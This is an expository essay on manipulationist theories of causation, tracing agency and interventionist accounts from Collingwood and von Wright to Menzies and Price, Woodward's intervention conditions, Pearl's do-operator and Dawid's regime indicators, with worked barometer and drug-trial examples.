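# Causation and Human Manipulation: Agency Theories, Interventionism and Causes No One Can Change

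## The idea that causes are things we can use to change other things

Manipulationist accounts of causation hold that a cause is something that would change its effect if it were changed in the right way. There are two kinds. On an agency theory, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Interventionists replace the agent with an intervention, which is a change to the supposed cause that comes from outside the system studied and can affect the outcome only through that cause, whether or not a human makes it. The idea behind both kinds has long been popular with people who run experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* quotes a 1979 textbook by Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, for whom causation implies that "by varying one factor I can make another vary". Until fairly recently, most philosophers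 thought the idea was a poor basis for a theory.

The appeal of this idea is easiest to see when something predicts an outcome but can't be used to change it. Heavy smokers often have yellow stains on their fingers, and they get lung cancer more often than other people, so stained fingers predict lung cancer. An insurer who knew nothing else about an applicant could use the stains to set a premium. But scrubbing off the stains, which are only correlated with the disease, would not prevent it, whereas giving up smoking, which is a cause, lowers the risk.

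A variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as how many cigarettes a person smokes in a day, or whether she has cancer. In this case, smoking is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause (the stains) and the outcome (cancer). It makes the two go together although neither affects the other. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects, so arrows run from smoking to stains and from smoking to cancer, but not between stains and cancer. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if things had been different, for instance that this patient would have stayed healthy if she had never smoked. Statisticians express much the same idea through potential outcomes, the outcomes a unit (a person, a plant, a plot of land) would have under each possible treatment. The effect of smoking on the patient is the difference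 between her potential outcomes as a smoker and as a non-smoker, and nobody can observe both.

People can stop smoking, but they cannot move the Moon, which nearly everyone takes to cause the tides, or set another person's age. The first philosophers to build theories on the link between causing and doing disagreed about whether a cause must be something humans could change.

### Handles, recipes and experiments

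R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher of history, gave the strictest answer in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). He thought the word "cause" had three senses. A historian who writes that a speech caused a minister to resign means that the speech gave the minister a motive. In practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, a cause is something people can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent something else. In theoretical science, a cause is a condition that guarantees its effect by itself, a usage Collingwood thought incoherent. In *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (1938), reprinted in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* as Collingwood (2014), he advised theorists to speak of laws and their instances, and practical people to speak of means and ends.

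If a cause is a handle, then to call one thing the cause of another is only to say that we can use the first to control the second. Collingwood argued that once we know that mosquito bites cause malaria, we need not ask whether preventing the bites would prevent the disease, because that is what the claim means. He considered a cause that nobody could manipulate a contradiction in terms. An event has many conditions, and he held that its cause, for a given person, is the one that person can produce or prevent. A motorist and a road engineer looking at the same crash could therefore both be right when the motorist blames the speed and the engineer blames the camber of the bend.

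In *Taking Control*, a study of manipulation in theories of causation, Strandin (2020) objects that this leaves no room for an untreatable genetic cause of a disease, which medicine can surely discover. But he finds the relativity less radical than it looks. The conditions of the crash exist regardless of who is looking, and only which one is called the "cause" depends on what someone can do. Philosophers with many different views accept that practical interests influence which condition people single out.

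In "Causation and Recipes" (1955), Douglas Gasking dropped the idea that causes are relative to individuals and used manipulation to explain what makes one of two linked events the cause and the other the effect. The standard answer, that the cause comes first, doesn't explain why everyone says that heat makes iron glow at 1,000°C and not the reverse, since the heat and the glow arrive together. Gasking traced the difference to our recipes. People have a general technique for making things hot, which is to put them on a fire, but none for making things glow. Heating iron this way also makes it glow. Gasking thought that if people had a general technique for making things glow, and it also heated iron, they would call the glow the cause of the heat.

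The details of Gasking's account do not hold up well. As Strandin points out, anything that gets hot enough glows, including water in a sealed vessel strong enough to contain it, so a general recipe for that much heat would also be a general recipe for glowing. More seriously, Gasking's conditions require every cause to have a general recipe and every effect to lack one, so no effect can cause anything further, which rules out causal chains.

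Gasking's treatment of causes out of human reach proved more durable. On his account, we can say that the melting of the polar ice cap raised the sea in a remote geological epoch, when there was nobody to melt it, because people can bring about other events of the same sort as the melting, and by doing so bring about other events of the same sort as the rise. The account therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same sort. Alexander Rosenberg objected in 1973 that what an ice cap shares with a bucket of ice is itself something causal, in which case Gasking was relying on the notion he meant to explain. Strandin thinks the objection fails in this case, because "water passing from solid to liquid" describes both without a causal term, but he grants that other cases may be harder.

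In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called p a cause of q just when we could make q happen by doing p, or could remove or prevent q by suppressing p. Popa, in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation*, credits him with being the first to connect causation as manipulability with experimental method, and the argument she quotes explains why experimenting is better than only observing. Suppose a system will stay in its current state unless someone interferes. An experimenter changes that state to a new one, and the system then runs on to some end-state. Nothing in the system's past can have been sufficient for the new state, because her intervention broke any chain of conditions leading up to it. A confounder produces both the supposed cause and the outcome, and it cannot have produced a state that the experimenter created herself.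 The argument requires her action to be independent of the system's past. Von Wright believed it was, because he held that actions have reasons, which are not causes.

Von Wright wanted to say that the eruption of Vesuvius caused the destruction of Pompeii, even though nobody can make a volcano erupt. To do so, he broke both events into smaller ones whose causes are of kinds that people can bring about. A stone falling from high above kills the man it hits, a roof collapses under a given load, and no one survives beyond a certain heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* raises a difficulty close to Rosenberg's. Two galaxies attract each other as the Earth attracts a falling stone because the same law of force operates in both cases, and that similarity has nothing to do with anyone's experience of acting.

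Popa thinks this criticism mistakes von Wright's position. Von Wright also wrote that to assume a causal bond between two things we cannot interfere with, p and q, is to assume that if we could produce p, we could thereby bring about q. A few years later, in *Causality and Determinism*, he added that such a statement is true or false whether or not anyone ever acquires the ability to produce p. On this reading, he needed only a counterfactual about a power nobody has, not an analogy between volcanoes and falling stones. The 1971 book contains both the analogy and the counterfactual, so the dispute is partly over which to treat as his official view. The counterfactual avoids the problem of similarity, but it leaves unclear how to judge what would happen if people could set off volcanoes.

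### Four readings of "can be changed"

Collingwood and von Wright would both have agreed that a cause is something people can change, but they would have meant quite different things by it. People read the phrase in at least four ways.

In the strictest version of this idea, which is Collingwood's, a cause must be something that people can change now with the means they have. This makes causal facts depend on the state of technology. Gasking used the polar ice as an example of something beyond human power, and Strandin remarks that global warming has since made it an awkward choice. If causes had to be changeable by people now, melting ice would have become a cause of rising seas only when humans became able to melt it, even though melting ice also raised the seas in earlier epochs.

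A more generous reading requires only that people could make the change in principle, if they had powers they happen to lack. Von Wright's "if we could produce p" fits this reading, and so, roughly, does the later agency theory of Peter Menzies and Huw Price. The reading works for volcanoes but less well for the very early universe, when temperatures were too high for atoms to exist, let alone agents. It is hard to say what we should imagine if we suppose that a human was present then and adjusted something.

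Most interventionists hold that a cause must be something that a suitable outside process could change, whether or not a person is involved. A storm that soaks one flower bed and misses the next may do what a gardener with a hose would have done. Scientists speak of a natural experiment when an unplanned process varies a cause independently of the outcome's other causes. James Woodward, the philosopher who has done most to develop this view and who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability, suggests that such a process may not even need to be physically possible. It may be enough that a well-grounded theory describes the change coherently and determines what would follow.

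The loosest reading requires no process at all. A researcher writes down equations for a system, stipulates a new value for one variable, leaves the other equations alone and works out what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl is the best-known user of this method. This reading gives a different answer from the outside-process reading when the model covers the entire universe. One can stipulate a different state for the universe today and calculate tomorrow's state from the laws, so today's state would count as a cause of tomorrow's, even though nothing outside the universe exists to make the change. Yet Pearl says that causality disappears in this case, since "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction", so even he seems to want something more than stipulation here.

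The choice of reading also matters in fields far from cosmology. For example, the statistician Paul Holland held that a cause must be a treatment a unit could have received. This rule excludes a person's sex or race only if we read "could" fairly strictly.

### Accounts that leave manipulation out

Most theories of causation don't mention changing anything. Many descend from David Hume, whose challenge the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* treats as the background to all later work. Hume argued that experience shows us one kind of event regularly following another, but never shows us the first making the second happen. Regularity theorists hold that causation is nothing more than this pattern. In the version in Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025), c causes e when c and e are next to each other in space and time, e comes after c, and events like c are regularly followed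 by events like e. Thomas Reid objected that night regularly follows day, but day does not cause night. The Earth's rotation causes both, much as smoking causes both stains and cancer.

David Lewis built his theory on counterfactuals. In the simplest case, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. To test this, we consider the possible world most like ours in which the first event doesn't occur. That world usually has the same past as ours, and a small, local violation of our laws of nature, which Lewis called a miracle, prevents the event without anyone having to intervene. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe based their accounts on physics instead. In a simple version of their approach, a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous process that transfers energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity.

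These theories disagree about whether an omission can be a cause. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant he was supposed to water, and it dries out and dies. Interventionists say his failure caused the death, because changing whether he waters the plant would change whether it dies. Lewis would agree, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he was convinced that his analysis had to allow absences as causes. On the energy-transfer view, the failure was not a cause, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. Regularity theorists could give either answer. Plants that get no water regularly die, which supports counting the omission as a cause. But Kistler's version requires contact, and an omission is not an event next to anything, so on his version the omission is not a cause.

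Most people would agree with Lewis and the interventionists that the gardener's failure to water the plant caused its death. But a stranger on the far side of town also failed to water it, and the plant would have lived if he had. By either counterfactual test his failure is a cause too, which hardly anyone would say. The energy-transfer theory avoids this result, but it also implies that the gardener's failure was not a cause.

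Some of the disagreement may arise because the theories address different kinds of causal claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates claims about particular events (the drought caused the famine) from claims about how one quantity influences another (how much one waters a plant influences how tall it grows). An energy-transfer theorist can accept that watering influences growth and still deny that a particular failure to water a plant caused its death. This distinction doesn't resolve every conflict. If gravity had turned out to act instantly at a distance, with nothing travelling between the bodies, it would have counted as a cause under interventionism but not under Salmon's or Dowe's theory.

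### Circularity and human-centredness

One of the two main complaints critics have made about manipulationist accounts is that they are circular. Manipulating something means causing it to change, so an explanation of causation in terms of manipulation seems to use the very notion it is meant to explain.

Von Wright anticipated this objection. If a man tries to open a window and it stays shut, he has not opened it. The window's opening is therefore part of the action of opening it, and the link between the two is logical. Only what follows, such as fresh air in the room, is an effect. Strandin notes that Donald Davidson, the leading defender of the view that actions are events with ordinary causes, would not have accepted this. The logical link depends on how the action is described. If the same event is described as a movement of the man's arm, the window may or may not open, as with any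 cause and effect. Von Wright's reply also commits him, as he acknowledged, to treating human action as a concept just as basic as causation.

The other complaint is that the accounts are too human-centred. The Moon was causing tides before there were people. Kistler lists among the central connotations of causation both that a cause can serve as a means to its effect and that whether one thing causes another does not depend on us. Manipulationists start from the first idea, and critics such as Daniel Hausman have accused them of tying causation much too closely to what humans can do in practice.

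It is difficult to answer both the complaint that this idea is circular and the complaint that it ties causation too closely to human action. If action is basic and causation is derived from it, as von Wright proposed, the circle may be broken, but defenders of the idea must explain why a notion drawn from human action should apply to galaxies. If any suitable outside process can take the place of human action, the tides present no special difficulty. But defenders must then define which processes are suitable, and the obvious definition, that they affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, relies on causal terms.

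## The barometer and the storm: causes as means open to a free agent

Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to answer both complaints in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993), which became the best-known modern statement of an agency theory. They defined a cause as something a free agent could bring about as an effective means of bringing about something else. Collingwood or Gasking might have said much the same, but Menzies and Price added probability. Smoking doesn't guarantee lung cancer, and quitting doesn't guarantee avoiding it, so they counted A as a means to B whenever B is more probable if an agent freely chooses to bring about A than if she freely chooses not to, with a cause that guarantees its effect as the extreme case.

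### Seeing the needle and setting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms only because air pressure affects both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads "low" on 90% of those days and on 10% of the others, and "high" otherwise. A storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others, whatever the barometer reads.

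Someone who hasn't looked at the barometer should give a storm a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Then she looks, and the reading is low. The probability of a low reading is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the probability of both a low reading and a storm is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.223. The probability of a storm given a low reading is therefore 0.223 / 0.34, or about 0.66. This is more than double the original figure because a low reading is good evidence of low pressure.

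Suppose that instead of looking, she opens the case and turns the needle to "low" herself. Her hand sets the needle's position, so she can't learn anything about the air outside from it. The pressure still has a 0.3 chance of being low, and the chance of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, as it was before. Turning the needle to "high" would also leave it at 0.31. She can't use the needle to bring about or prevent a storm, so on the agency theory, the reading does not cause the storm.

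Menzies and Price called probabilities of this sort agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability B would have if an agent brought about A "ab initio", or from scratch, by her own free choice. Nobody can lower the air pressure over a whole district, a difficulty Menzies and Price took up separately, but we can easily state the agent probabilities for someone who could.

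| What the agent does | Probability of low pressure | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Sees a low reading | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Sees a high reading | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Turns the needle to "low" | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Turns the needle to "high" | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Lowers the air pressure | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Raises the air pressure | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Agent probabilities also give causation a direction, which ordinary probabilities don't. If A makes B more probable, B must also make A more probable. A low reading raises the chance of a storm from 0.31 to 0.66, and a storm raises the chance that the barometer read low from 0.34 to about 0.72. Low pressure and a low reading also make each other more probable, although the pressure causes the reading and not the reverse. But an agent who lowered the pressure would raise the chance of a low reading from 0.1 to 0.9, while turning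 the needle would not change the pressure.

Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes, who had earlier tried to define causes as events that raise the probability of other events, needed two extra conditions to get this result. The cause had to come before its effect, and no still earlier event could "screen off" one from the other. Air pressure does so here, since on a low-pressure day the chance of a storm is 0.8 whether the barometer reads low or high. Many philosophers distrust the requirement about time because of cases like Gasking's glowing iron. In *The Direction of Causation*, a conference paper from 1992, Price argued that a theory of causation should explain both what distinguishes a cause from its effect and why effects never, or almost never, come first. Simply defining causes as the earlier events leaves the second unexplained.

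### Ramsey, Cartwright and the visit to the doctor

The idea of deriving the direction of causation from action predates Collingwood's account of causes as handles. In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey treated laws of nature as rules we use in judging what to expect. He marked off the past as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions. A woman can find out whether it rained yesterday before she decides anything, but she can't find out whether her lamp will be on in a minute without knowing whether she means to switch it on. Price also credited Ramsey with the idea that an agent considering an act regards it as having no outside causes.

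Price's more immediate target was an argument by Nancy Cartwright. Bertrand Russell had written in 1913 that the law of causality was a relic, like the monarchy, and that physicists had stopped looking for causes. Cartwright replied in 1979, as Van Aken recounts in *Causal Interactionism* (2018), that we need causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. She also concluded that no one could reduce causes to statistics. In "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" (1991), Price argued that if we take the idea of an effective strategy as basic, we can define causes in terms of probabilities after all, provided these are the agent's probabilities.

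Strandin explains the difference with a visit to the doctor. People who go to the doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't, so anyone who sees a man go in has some reason to think he is ill. But the man can't make himself more likely to be well by staying at home. This is an old problem for evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news about how things will turn out, and so seems to advise people to avoid doctors. Price defended the theory by arguing that a person who regards the visit as up to him can't also treat it as a symptom, so for him the correlation with illness vanishes, and the theory gives sensible advice without any information about causes.

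Menzies disagreed with his co-author about this. He thought that agents need a causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause. The disagreement matters because if an agent must know what causes what before she can work out her agent probabilities, defining causation in terms of those probabilities is circular. The barometer calculation seems to rely on such causal knowledge, since it kept the chance of low pressure at 0.3 when the needle turned on the grounds that needles don't move the atmosphere. But someone who knew nothing about barometers could also get to 0.31 by turning the needle to "low" on several hundred days and counting the storms. So she needs no causal knowledge to learn the number, as long as her turning of the needle is free in the right way, but it is hard to say what that way is.

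### Causes and colours

The title of the 1993 paper calls causation a "secondary quality", a term philosophers use mainly for colours, sounds and smells. On one common theory, something is red if normal observers, in standard conditions, would see it as red. To explain redness, then, we have to mention how people respond to it, which we don't have to do for mass or shape. Menzies and Price thought philosophers had paid too much attention to passive sensation, when people also act on things. They proposed explaining the concept of a cause by our experience as agents, much as we explain the concept of red by our experience as observers.

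Menzies and Price hoped the comparison with colour would help with four standard objections to agency theories. Critics said that the theories are circular, that they are human-centred, that they confuse how we find out about causes with what causes are, and that they can't deal with causes outside anyone's control, such as the movements of continental plates that set off earthquakes. Menzies and Price argued that each objection has a parallel in the theory of colour, and that the familiar answer to the parallel objection also works for causes.

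Critics charged agency theorists with confusing the evidence for causal claims with the facts that make them true. Everyone accepts that experiments are the best evidence for causal claims, but a thermometer also gives good evidence of a fever, and nobody thinks that a fever is a thermometer reading. Menzies and Price replied that their theory keeps the evidence and the fact apart. The way a wall looks is our best evidence of its colour, yet a white wall looks red under a red lamp. The frequencies people observe when they act can also mislead them. If someone turned the needle to "low" on ten days, there is about one chance in 18 that six or more storms would follow. If that happened, she would have some reason to believe that the needle causes storms, but she would be wrong, because the agent probability of a storm would still be 0.31.

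This is a good answer to the charge as the critics put it, but it doesn't show that the theory is right. Someone who thinks causes are like fevers can agree that the evidence and the fact may not match, and still hold that the fact has nothing to do with agents. Menzies and Price needed the comparison with colour to rule this out, but whether causation is more like redness or a fever is what the two sides disagree about.

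### Is "bringing about" already causal?

The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because the definition mentions bringing about twice: the agent brings about A, and thereby brings about B. Agent probabilities can replace the second mention. The claim that the agent brings about a storm by turning the needle becomes the claim that a storm is more probable if she turns it. But this claim still refers to her turning the needle, which means causing it to move.

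Menzies and Price accepted that, on their theory, a person has to grasp the idea of acting before she can grasp the idea of a cause, but they denied that she needs a causal concept to grasp the idea of acting. They again drew on the case of colour. If "red" means "looks red to normal observers", a learner seems to need to understand "red" already in order to understand its definition. In practice, a child learns the word by being shown a few red things and noticing how they look alike, not from a definition. Similarly, they argued, people learn early in life what it is to bring something about, from direct experience of "doing one thing and thence achieving another". They thus traced the idea of a cause to our experience of acting successfully, whereas Hume had looked for its origin in our experience of one event following another.

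Woodward objected that this picture of learning is too simple. Much of what we learn about causes consists of skills and habits that don't come from conscious experience, and some of it depends on mechanisms built into the brain. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replied that Woodward had misunderstood the word "experience". He and Menzies had meant the experience of doing something, as when a school advertises for applicants with teaching experience and wants people who have taught, not people who have only watched lessons. Whether children come to think about causes by acting is a question for psychologists, who have looked for evidence in toddlers and even in rats.

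The phrase "ab initio" raises a more serious problem. In 1991 Price wrote that to introduce an agent is in effect to assume that the act has "an independent causal history". He needed this assumption because if low pressure had moved the needle, or the hand that moved it, the needle's position would again be evidence of a storm. But as Strandin points out, this is an assumption about causes, and it doesn't seem to be part of what a child experiences when she pulls a string and a bell rings. It is hard to see why she would need any view about what caused her to pull.

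Strandin also argues that once we state the assumption openly, the argument no longer needs an agent. Suppose a radioactive atom decaying inside the case sometimes makes the needle jump to "low" at random. Storms would follow 31% of those jumps, the same share as when a person turns the needle. The needle's position just has to be independent of the air pressure, and an event with no history at all would achieve that as well as a free choice. A free choice isn't always enough either, because a person may freely decide to match the needle to the pressure. Menzies came to accept much of this. In a 2006 review of Woodward's book *Making Things Happen*, he wrote that it was better to give up reduction and use a notion of intervention "that bears its causal character on its face".

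### From what causes are to why we talk about them

Price responded differently. As early as 1992 he had said that he was explaining how we come to speak in causal terms, not what causation is. In the 2014 paper he called this work "philosophical anthropology" and stopped trying to define causation by reducing it to something else. He also conceded part of the charge of circularity. If we ask what a world must contain for there to be any causation in it, "agency" is no help as an answer, because acting is itself a kind of causing. Price compares this answer to saying that bricks have to be made from a special kind of brick. He denies that he and Menzies were trying to answer that question, and thinks their appeal to direct experience does work as a reply about how people acquire the concept. But he now believes they needed that reply only because they had asked for a definition.

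Price prefers to ask why creatures like us came to think and speak about causes at all. A theorist can answer this by describing early humans as causing things, choosing between options and getting results. This isn't circular, because the early humans have to be agents but don't need to understand the description or think of themselves as agents. Price imagines one of them, Alice, pointing at a tomato and grunting "red" to another, Bob. We can explain what she is doing by saying that tomatoes produce a certain visual response in her, although she has no concept of a visual response. Similarly, a linguist can use the words "subject" and "verb" to explain how toddlers learn to talk.

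In an earlier paper on what he calls causal perspectivalism, Price (2005) described the viewpoint such creatures must have. A person deciding what to do sorts the world into options, which she takes to be up to her, and fixtures, which are everything else. Anything she knows, or could find out before choosing, must be a fixture, because she can't regard something as both already known and hers to decide. To act is to move something from the options to the fixtures. This partly answers Strandin, because it uses what an agent can know when she decides to explain why she treats her act as having no outside causes. While she is still deciding where to put the needle, she can't use its position as a clue to the weather. But this account describes only how things look to her. If the air pressure affected her mood, and her mood affected where she put the needle, the needle would still predict storms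 without her knowing why.

The revision removes the circle, but largely by giving up the definition that the circle threatened. Price expects critics to complain that he now ignores the question of what causation is, and in other work he defends his reasons for leaving it alone. We also learn less about a thing than we might hope from an account of why people have a concept of it. Strandin observes that every concept has a history involving human interests. People probably acquired the concept of weight through lifting things and the concept of water partly through drinking and drowning, but nobody concludes that a stone's mass depends on us. We therefore need some further reason to say that causation is like colour and unlike mass.

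Price does offer one, about the direction of causation. He wrote in 1992 that the asymmetry between cause and effect is, in a certain sense, "a product of our own asymmetric perspective on the world". He later argued that agents whose sense of time ran opposite to ours would see causes running the other way, and that neither they nor we would be mistaken. Strandin replies that this is a claim about causation, not only about the way people talk. It conflicts with every theory on which the direction of causation is an objective feature of the world, and calling it anthropology doesn't remove the conflict. That seems right, and it also means that Price hasn't simply changed the subject, since he and other philosophers still disagree about the direction of causation itself.

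David Papineau presented *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?* as a mirror image of a paper by Price. He began from the fork asymmetry, a statistical pattern in which joint effects of one cause tend to be correlated with each other, as storms are with low barometer readings, whereas independent causes of one effect generally aren't. Price had rejected attempts to get the direction of causation from this pattern, and used human agency to explain both the pattern and the direction. Papineau thought the pattern could explain the direction of causation and agency as well. If he is right, Price has the explanation backwards, and people can act for the sake of the future but not the past because of how correlations are arranged in the world.

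*Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* treats Price's theory as a description of the rules we follow when we use causal words, and argues that our experience of manipulating things can't account for everything we say about particular events. A stock example used against probabilistic theories suggests how it might fall short. A golfer's ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it, and after bouncing off a tree it drops in anyway. No golfer would arrange for a squirrel to kick the ball as a means of holing it, because that makes success much less likely. Yet many people would say that this kick was one of the causes of the ball going in.

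Woodward agrees with much of Price's story, including that we developed a notion of causation because we can sometimes change one thing by changing another. He disagrees with Price about whether that relation depends on us. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, argue that our causal concepts and strategies exploit an "infrastructure" in the actual world, and that we shouldn't expect them to be reliable guides in worlds without it. Applied to the barometer, this seems more satisfying than a story about agents alone. Our interest in controlling things explains why we care about the difference between 0.66 and 0.31, but turning the needle leaves the chance of a storm at 0.31 because of facts about barometers and the atmosphere.

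DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, tries to keep what both sides have right. He argues that Price's argument that causation depends on an agent's perspective rests on an unacceptable premise. In his view, we pick out causes through human concerns and practices, but the relation we pick out is objective and would be the same from any agent's point of view.

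## The drug and the placebo: what counts as an intervention

On the agency theory, an agent who freely turns a barometer's needle breaks its connection with the weather, but this depends on how she decides where to turn it. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure on another instrument each morning, then turns the needle to "low" on low-pressure days and to "high" on all others. With the invented figures used earlier, storms follow on 80% of the days when she chooses "low" and 10% of the days when she chooses "high". The needle now predicts storms better than it did when she left it alone, but it still has no effect on them.

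Woodward points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this example works on either of the usual views of free will. Whether her choice counts as free because nobody coerced her or because nothing determined it, the needle will still be correlated with the storms. Price's assumption that the act has an independent causal history would exclude this case, but it has little to do with what people usually mean by a free action, and it is still too weak.

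Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 200 patients. She gives a new pill to the 100 who get heads and nothing to the 100 who get tails. The drug in the pill is useless, but patients who receive treatment expect to get better, and this expectation helps them recover (the placebo effect). Of the patients who took the pill, 60 recover, compared with 40 of the others. The researcher acted freely, and the coin had no connection with how ill anyone was. Recovery is more probable if she gives a patient the drug than if she doesn't, so the drug causes recovery according to the agency theory's test. But 60 patients would also have recovered if the pills had contained only sugar. Being given a pill does help these patients, and the test goes wrong because it doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the drug.

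### Woodward's four conditions

In both examples, something links the act to the outcome without going through the supposed cause. Air pressure influences both the experimenter's choice and the storm, and the researcher's act reaches the patients' health through their expectations. Woodward's definition of an intervention rules out links of both kinds. Call the supposed cause X, the outcome Y, and whatever changes the supposed cause I. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

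- **M1.** I is the only cause of X, so it overrides whatever normally determines X.
- **M2.** I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The researcher breaks this condition, because giving someone a pill affects recovery through expectation as well as through any effect of the drug.
- **M3.** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter with the second instrument breaks this condition, because the air pressure determines what she does and also affects the storm.
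- **M4.** I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the route from I through X to Y. The researcher breaks this condition too, since what patients expect is another cause of recovery and she has changed it.

Neither example violates M1. The trial would violate it if the sickest patients who got tails bought the drug themselves, because then the severity of their illness, and not only the coin, would determine who took it.

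An action counts as an intervention only with respect to a particular outcome. Handing out the pill is not an intervention on drug-taking with respect to recovery, but it probably is one with respect to the amount of the drug in a patient's blood, because expectation doesn't alter that amount. To make it an intervention with respect to recovery, the researcher can give the other patients a dummy pill that looks the same. Both groups then expect the same thing, and the coin determines only whether the pill contains the drug. Many drug trials work this way. Woodward describes an intervention as an ideal experiment for finding out whether X causes Y.

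Woodward worded the conditions slightly differently in *Making Things Happen* (2003). As Strandin explains, the book requires I to be statistically independent of every cause of Y that is not on the route through X. This is stricter than M3 if some correlations have no causal explanation. If every correlation has one, the requirement excludes only one thing that the book's other conditions don't, a common cause of I and Y.

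For Woodward, X causes Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. But X can influence Y in two ways that cancel out. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself can cause clots. If the two influences balanced exactly, giving women the pill would leave the rate of clots unchanged. Woodward would then say that the pill is not a "total" cause of clots but is still a "direct" one. To show that it is a direct cause, we need two interventions at once, one that holds pregnancy fixed and another that changes who takes the pill.

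Geneticists do something similar when one set of genes acts as a backup for another. Switching off the main set may not change a trait, because the backup takes over. So they keep the backup switched off while they vary the main set, and see whether the trait changes.

### Replacing an equation

Pearl represents an intervention as a change to a set of equations. Each equation describes a mechanism, by giving the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes and a leftover term for everything the model omits. Gong and Zhu (2019), in *Info Intervention*, illustrate the method with a treatment, an outcome and a confounder. Suppose the confounder is how severe a patient's illness is, and that, in invented units:

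- Severity = S
- Dose = S + D
- Days ill = 10 + 4S − Dose

D stands for the doctor's other reasons for prescribing more or less. According to the last equation, each extra unit of the drug shortens the illness by a day. But doctors give more of it to sicker patients. If S and D vary independently and to the same extent, a patient whose dose is one unit higher is on average half a unit sicker. The extra severity adds two days and the extra dose removes one, so patients on higher doses are ill longer, by an average of one day per unit.

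Pearl writes do(Dose = 5) for setting the dose to 5, as opposed to finding out that it is 5. To work out what would happen, we replace the equation for the dose with "Dose = 5" and leave the other equations alone. On a causal graph, this means erasing every arrow that points to the dose. The dose now carries no information about severity, and the illness is a day shorter under do(Dose = 6) than under do(Dose = 5).

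Equations can match all the data and still be wrong about interventions. Suppose that the moisture of a flower bed is twice the amount of water it gets, plus U, which stands for other factors such as drainage. Growth is three times the moisture, plus V, which stands for factors such as seed quality. If we substitute the moisture equation into the growth equation, growth becomes six times the water, plus 3U + V. This combined equation fits every observation equally well. But if someone dried out the soil with a fan and watered as usual, the original growth equation would predict less growth, while the combined equation, which leaves out moisture, would predict no change. Woodward holds that the right equations are the ones that give correct answers about such interventions. *Causal Inference* (2025) likewise explains that a graph's arrows have no causal meaning until we add assumptions about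 how the system behaves under outside interventions.

Pearl's and Woodward's definitions usually agree, but they have different uses. In the drug trial, do(Drug = taken) leaves the patients' expectations unchanged by stipulation, so a correct model would show no effect on recovery. That answer is right, but Pearl's definition doesn't specify how the researcher could get it from real patients. Woodward's conditions, M1 to M4, apply to a process, such as a coin toss followed by a pill, so she can check whether her trial meets them. His definition also raises the question of whether such a process has to be possible, which matters most for causes like the Moon.

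The definitions also differ in what causes an intervention may have. Strandin compares them with Ramsey's agent, who regards her act as having no outside causes. Pearl's interventions have no causes inside the modeled system. Woodward's can have causes there, as long as those causes don't also affect the outcome by another route. A doctor who gave the drug only to patients in even-numbered beds could meet Woodward's definition even if the model included bed numbers, as long as the beds had nothing to do with recovery.

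### Recording whether someone set the value

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the statistician Philip Dawid represents the difference between seeing and setting with a separate variable, the "regime indicator". For a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't, the indicator has three values: 1 means someone imposes the treatment, 0 means someone withholds it, and "idle" means the choice is left to whatever normally determines it. The indicator has no probability distribution. Dawid's earlier *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) treats it as a parameter that identifies which set of probabilities we are talking about.

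A doctor usually has data from the idle regime and wants to know what would happen if she imposed the treatment. She can use the data directly if the probability of each outcome, given the treatment a patient got, is the same in both regimes. The barometer fails this test, since a low reading predicts a storm only when nobody has set the needle. But once we also know the air pressure, the probability of a storm doesn't depend on the regime. We can therefore use data from an untouched barometer to work out what setting the needle would do, as long as the data include the pressure.

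Regimes can differ in more than how patients come to be treated. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) uses the indicator to distinguish randomised treatment from routine care, and allows for differences in the care surrounding a treatment. In a graph, an arrow from the indicator to a variable means the variable may respond differently to its causes in different regimes. We could draw the placebo effect with one arrow from the indicator to taking the drug and another directly to recovery.

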